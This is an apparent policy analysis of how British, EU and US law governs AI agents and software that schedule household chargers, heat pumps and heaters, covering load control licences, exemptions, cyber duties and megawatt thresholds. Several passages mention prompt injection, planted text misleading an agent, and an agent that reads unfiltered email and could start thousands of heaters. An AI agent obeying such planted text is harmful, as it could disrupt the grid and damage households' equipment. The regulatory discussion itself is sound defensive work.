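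These rules determine who must take precautions, while contracts, negligence law and product liability mostly determine who pays for damage such as a frozen pipe or a ruined compressor. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, so a household could claim for injury or damage caused by a defective agent without proving that its developer was careless.

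### Britain's load control licence

The licence covers two roles, and one company can hold both. A load controller creates a control signal, or alters one to change what an appliance does. A flexibility service provider signs the contract under which a household or small business lets someone control its appliances. The provider is responsible to the customer even if another company sends the commands, and it must join the Energy Ombudsman scheme for complaints.

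The UK government's December 2025 draft also covered anyone who controlled when a signal was sent. The government dropped this provision in August 2026 because it now understands that each signal contains its own timing. Dropping it works if chargers reject commands that arrive after their scheduled start time. Somebody should check that they do, because genuine commands took effect hours late in the German laboratory study.

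Three licence conditions matter most for an AI agent. Condition 8 requires load controllers to join the industry codes that govern the grid, although those codes don't yet contain rules written for load controllers. Condition 9 sets cyber security duties. Condition 10, the "load control check", requires a load controller to assess how its instructions could affect appliances and the wider electricity system, and to use validated data.

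Condition 10 is the closest British law comes to requiring a runtime gate. Of the 25 organisations that commented on its wording, 14 agreed and 6 disagreed. Critics objected that the phrase "unintended or adverse consequences" could mean almost anything, and that load controllers often can't see the state of the network. The UK government replied that it expects reasonable steps against foreseeable risks and won't hold companies responsible for matters beyond their reasonable control. It has promised guidance and asked companies what checks they already use.

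Prompt injection is surely foreseeable by now, given the published tests. A load controller whose agent reads unfiltered email and can start 10,000 heaters would struggle to argue otherwise. It is much less clear whether reasonable steps include building a network twin, since few load controllers have the data to do so.

Ofgem will run the scheme. Its *Smart Secure Electricity Systems* (2026) sets out lighter application requirements for companies that already hold an electricity supply licence. Ofgem also decided that any application it hasn't processed within nine months will count as granted. This prevents a backlog from forcing companies to stop trading, but some could receive a licence before Ofgem has finished checking them.

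### Security duties from 300 megawatts

Under the Bill, a company that could control 300 megawatts or more of load, counted from its appliances' ratings, would become an "operator of essential services". It would have to notify a regulator within three months of reaching the threshold, take proportionate measures against security incidents, and report serious ones. Ofgem and the energy ministry would regulate it jointly, and could inspect and fine it. Out-Law's *New cyber security requirements for energy industry as UK ramps up scrutiny* reports that the largest fines would depend on turnover. As a last resort, Ofgem could revoke a company's load control licence for breaking these rules.

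According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), regulated companies would have 24 hours to send a first notice of an incident and 72 hours to send a fuller report. They would also have to report significant breaches that haven't yet disrupted a service. For a fleet, that could include a breach in which an intruder obtained an agent's key but hadn't used it.

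Load controllers will use the Cyber Assessment Framework, a structured set of security outcomes, to show that they meet their security duties. One version will apply to controllers above 300 megawatts (Tier 1) and another to those below (Tier 2). The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Large load controllers tier 1 cyber assessment framework and associated guidance* explains that load controllers need their own version because they rely more on ordinary IT and are more interconnected than traditional energy companies.

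The Bill is not yet law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and Business Quarter reports that the Lords will consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. After the Bill passes, the load control duties will still need secondary legislation before they begin. The licence depends on separate regulations, which the government intended to put before Parliament in autumn 2026. Companies planning around these dates will need to confirm that it has done so.

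| British duty | Planned start |
|---|---|
| Licence applications open | March 2027 |
| Smart function and minimum technical standards for new home batteries and electric heating | 31 December 2027 |
| Licence required | March 2028 |
| First licensed controllers below 300 MW must meet Tier 2 | About September 2029 |
| Duties for controllers of 300 MW or more | No date yet |

A company that wants the full benefit of Ofgem's nine-month rule should apply by about June 2027. If it applies later, the nine months could run past the end of the transition period in March 2028. The UK government says the automatic grant also applies if Ofgem hasn't decided by the end of that period, which would remove the problem, but Ofgem's decision mentions only the nine months.

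### The proposed exemptions

In August 2026, the UK government proposed three exemptions from the licence and took comments until 7 September. Class A covers companies that control only appliances outside the scheme, such as public chargers. Class B covers flexibility service providers whose customers are all larger businesses. Class C covers load control done only for the customer's benefit, not to provide services to network operators or wholesale electricity traders.

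Class C is the most important for AI agents because it depends on why a company controls devices, not how many. A manufacturer whose cloud service moves 500 megawatts of heat pumps to the cheapest hours could be exempt if it has no link to the electricity markets, although the 500-megawatt step on the grid would be the same whatever its reason. In 2024, the government suggested that responding to time-of-use tariffs could count as licensable load control, but it narrowed the scheme after companies objected that it would cover ordinary energy saving.

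The manufacturer might still have duties under the Bill, since the UK government describes the 300-megawatt test without any exceptions based on purpose. But that description dates from March 2026, before the government proposed Class C, and the secondary legislation could align the two schemes.

The government is also considering an exemption for small load controllers, with a threshold of 1, 5, 10 or 35 megawatts. A 35-megawatt threshold would let a company control about 5,000 home chargers without a licence.

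### Three cases under the British rules

A company whose AI agent schedules 400 megawatts of home chargers and sells the flexibility to NESO clearly needs a licence and is above the 300-megawatt threshold. If it has contracts with the drivers, it is also a flexibility service provider. It would still have all of these duties if it bought the model from another company.

If the chargers were public, the company would need no licence, because the licence doesn't cover public chargers. It would still have security duties, because public chargers count towards the 300 megawatts. Planted text that misleads the agent is a security incident in the ordinary sense, but the security rules may not apply if the agent misreads a price and starts every charger at once, because nobody has breached anything. The load control check would cover such a mistake, but only licensed companies have to carry it out.

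Responsibility is harder to assign when customers connect a general assistant to their own heat pumps. When the assistant tells a heat pump to stop until 7 pm, the assistant's provider has arguably created a control signal, although one could also say that the customer created it with the provider's tool. The provider would probably be exempt under Class C, because it acts for the customer.

The UK government says it intends a company to lose that exemption if it trades in the wholesale market or sells flexibility to NESO, whether or not that business can be linked to the load control in question. An AI company that sold flexibility from its own data centres could therefore need a licence because its assistant also adjusts heat pumps. It might avoid this by keeping the two businesses in separate legal entities, but the rule probably wasn't meant to work that way.

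The 300-megawatt test is also hard to apply to such a provider. The provider would reach the threshold at 150,000 connected homes if each had a 2-kilowatt heat pump, but it may not know how many of its users have connected one or how large the pumps are. It is unclear from the texts whether a company "manages" appliances that it can reach only because customers have linked their accounts.

Developers have the fewest duties when they publish open-source software that people run at home, because they send no commands and hold no keys. The householder creates the control signals, and the definition published in August contains no exception for people who control their own appliances. Class C would normally exempt them. Read literally, though, Class C might not apply if they used the software to deliver a reduction they had promised to an electricity supplier, because the supplier trades in the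 wholesale market. Nobody is likely to prosecute a householder for this, but Ofgem's promised guide to who needs a licence should cover this case.

How the rules treat software updates is a more serious uncertainty. The UK government says a manufacturer needs no licence to send an update that doesn't "configure or change a load control response". It doesn't say whether an update that does so needs one. Suppose the 50,000 homes from the earlier example all run the same free program, and a new version moves the default charging time to 2 am. The update could shift all 350 megawatts, even though no organisation ever controlled those chargers in the sense the rules use. Changing a commercial assistant's model or instructions raises the same problem.

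### European Union

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, puts most of the responsibility on manufacturers. It covers connected hardware and software, along with any cloud service that the manufacturer provides and the product needs in order to work. A charger manufacturer's cloud service is therefore part of the regulated product. A load controller's independent cloud platform generally isn't, though other EU rules may cover it.

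Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The main duties begin on 11 December 2027, when products must be secure by design and manufacturers must normally provide security updates for at least five years. The Act lists general-purpose virtual assistants for smart homes among its "important" products, which face stricter checks before sale. It exempts free software that nobody supplies commercially, and gives lighter duties to organisations that support open-source projects meant for commercial use.

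The NIS2 Directive covers companies that provide aggregation or demand response, but mostly those with at least 50 employees or with turnover and assets above €10 million. A firm with 30 employees that controls 500 megawatts of load could fall outside it unless the firm met the financial thresholds or a government designated it individually. Britain's threshold matches the physical risk better because it is set in megawatts.

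The electricity cybersecurity code, Delegated Regulation 2024/1366, comes closer. It has been in force since June 2024 and applies to organisations whose compromise could disturb electricity flows between countries. National authorities use an index of organisations' effect on the grid to identify these "high-impact" and "critical-impact" organisations, and aggregators can be among them. They must manage their cyber risks to a common standard and report a serious attack within four hours of establishing that it is reportable. Because the code deals with attacks, it offers little protection against an agent's accidental errors.

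The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, covers mistakes, but only for some systems. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The Act's introductory text describes such components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. An AI system that decides when to disconnect an overloaded transformer would probably qualify, but an agent that schedules car charging to save money probably wouldn't.

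The strictest rules could therefore apply to an AI system that checks commands but not to the agent that sends them. But the Act's formal definition of a safety component also includes components whose failure endangers people or property, and a regulator could argue that this covers an agent that controls 400 megawatts. A company that gives a general-purpose model such a safety role can become the legal "provider" of a high-risk system, with duties that include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

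These high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind.

### United States

In the United States, mandatory reliability standards come from NERC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Section 215 of the Federal Power Act limits them to the bulk power system and excludes local distribution. The standards cover large generators, transmission companies, grid operators and some distribution utilities. NERC's established registration categories don't include companies that only schedule household devices.

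One security standard, CIP-002, happens to use the same 300-megawatt figure as Britain. It places extra duties on systems that can automatically disconnect at least that much load under common control, but only for the under-frequency and under-voltage load shedding that the reliability standards require. A commercial platform that could switch off 400 megawatts of chargers would have none of those duties, even though it could affect the grid at least as much.

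A utility that switches its own customers' water heaters may already be on NERC's register because of its other work. Even if it is, the security standards apply to its load-switching system only if a fault or misuse could affect the bulk grid within 15 minutes. A large fleet of heaters might meet that test, but an engineer would have to show how.

FERC's Order 2222 lets companies combine small devices, totalling as little as 100 kilowatts, and sell their services in regional wholesale markets. Companies that take part must meet the market's rules on metering, data and coordination with the local utility, but these rules don't apply to a company that only optimises its customers' bills. State regulators and contracts with utilities impose some duties on companies outside these markets. Device security depends largely on state laws such as California's, which requires "reasonable" security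 features, and on a voluntary federal label.

The company with 400 megawatts of chargers would therefore need no federal licence, and neither would the general assistant or the home software. Anyone approving an American fleet has to write limits on the agent into the contract, because federal law mostly doesn't set them.

### Cost to small firms and gaps below the threshold

Companies have reasonable objections to the British plan. The UK government estimates that compliance would cost some small firms more than 10% of their revenue, because they lack many of the required staff and procedures that large firms already have. The government admits that its evidence is limited. Ten organisations commented on its cyber security cost estimates. Seven broadly confirmed them and two called them too low, but most respondents to that question described themselves as large load controllers.

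Some respondents to the government's consultation also warned that manufacturers might remove or cut back smart features to avoid regulatory risk. Delay is also a problem for the grid, because Britain wants household flexibility to grow from about 2.5 gigawatts in 2023 to between 10 and 12 gigawatts by 2030, and would otherwise have to build more power stations and cables. Some firms that control close to 300 megawatts could have to join, leave and rejoin industry arrangements as their fleets grow and shrink.

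Other critics think the rules are too weak. *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that a House of Lords committee called for wider cyber security regulation and better-resourced regulators. *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* (Howse, 2026) quotes parliamentarians who found an "AI-shaped hole" in the Bill. The government has since tabled an amendment on investigating AI security incidents but left the details to later legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

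Licensing thresholds are especially weak when companies share technology. Under a 35-megawatt exemption, nine companies with 34 megawatts each would control 306 megawatts without a licence. If one platform creates or changes their signals, the platform counts as a load controller, which mostly closes the gap. But if the companies only use the same AI model, price forecast or set of instructions, no one has to add up their load. A small company can also overload a local network if its customers live close together. The UK government recognises this risk, but says it can't exclude such clusters from an exemption in the first phase of licensing.

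The government could attach conditions to the exemption, and it suggests Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate, as one. The certificate would help against intruders but not against an agent that misunderstands a request. It would cost a small company little more to report once a year how many megawatts it can switch, in which areas, and which platform and AI model it uses. Ofgem could then see when many exempt companies depend on the same system.
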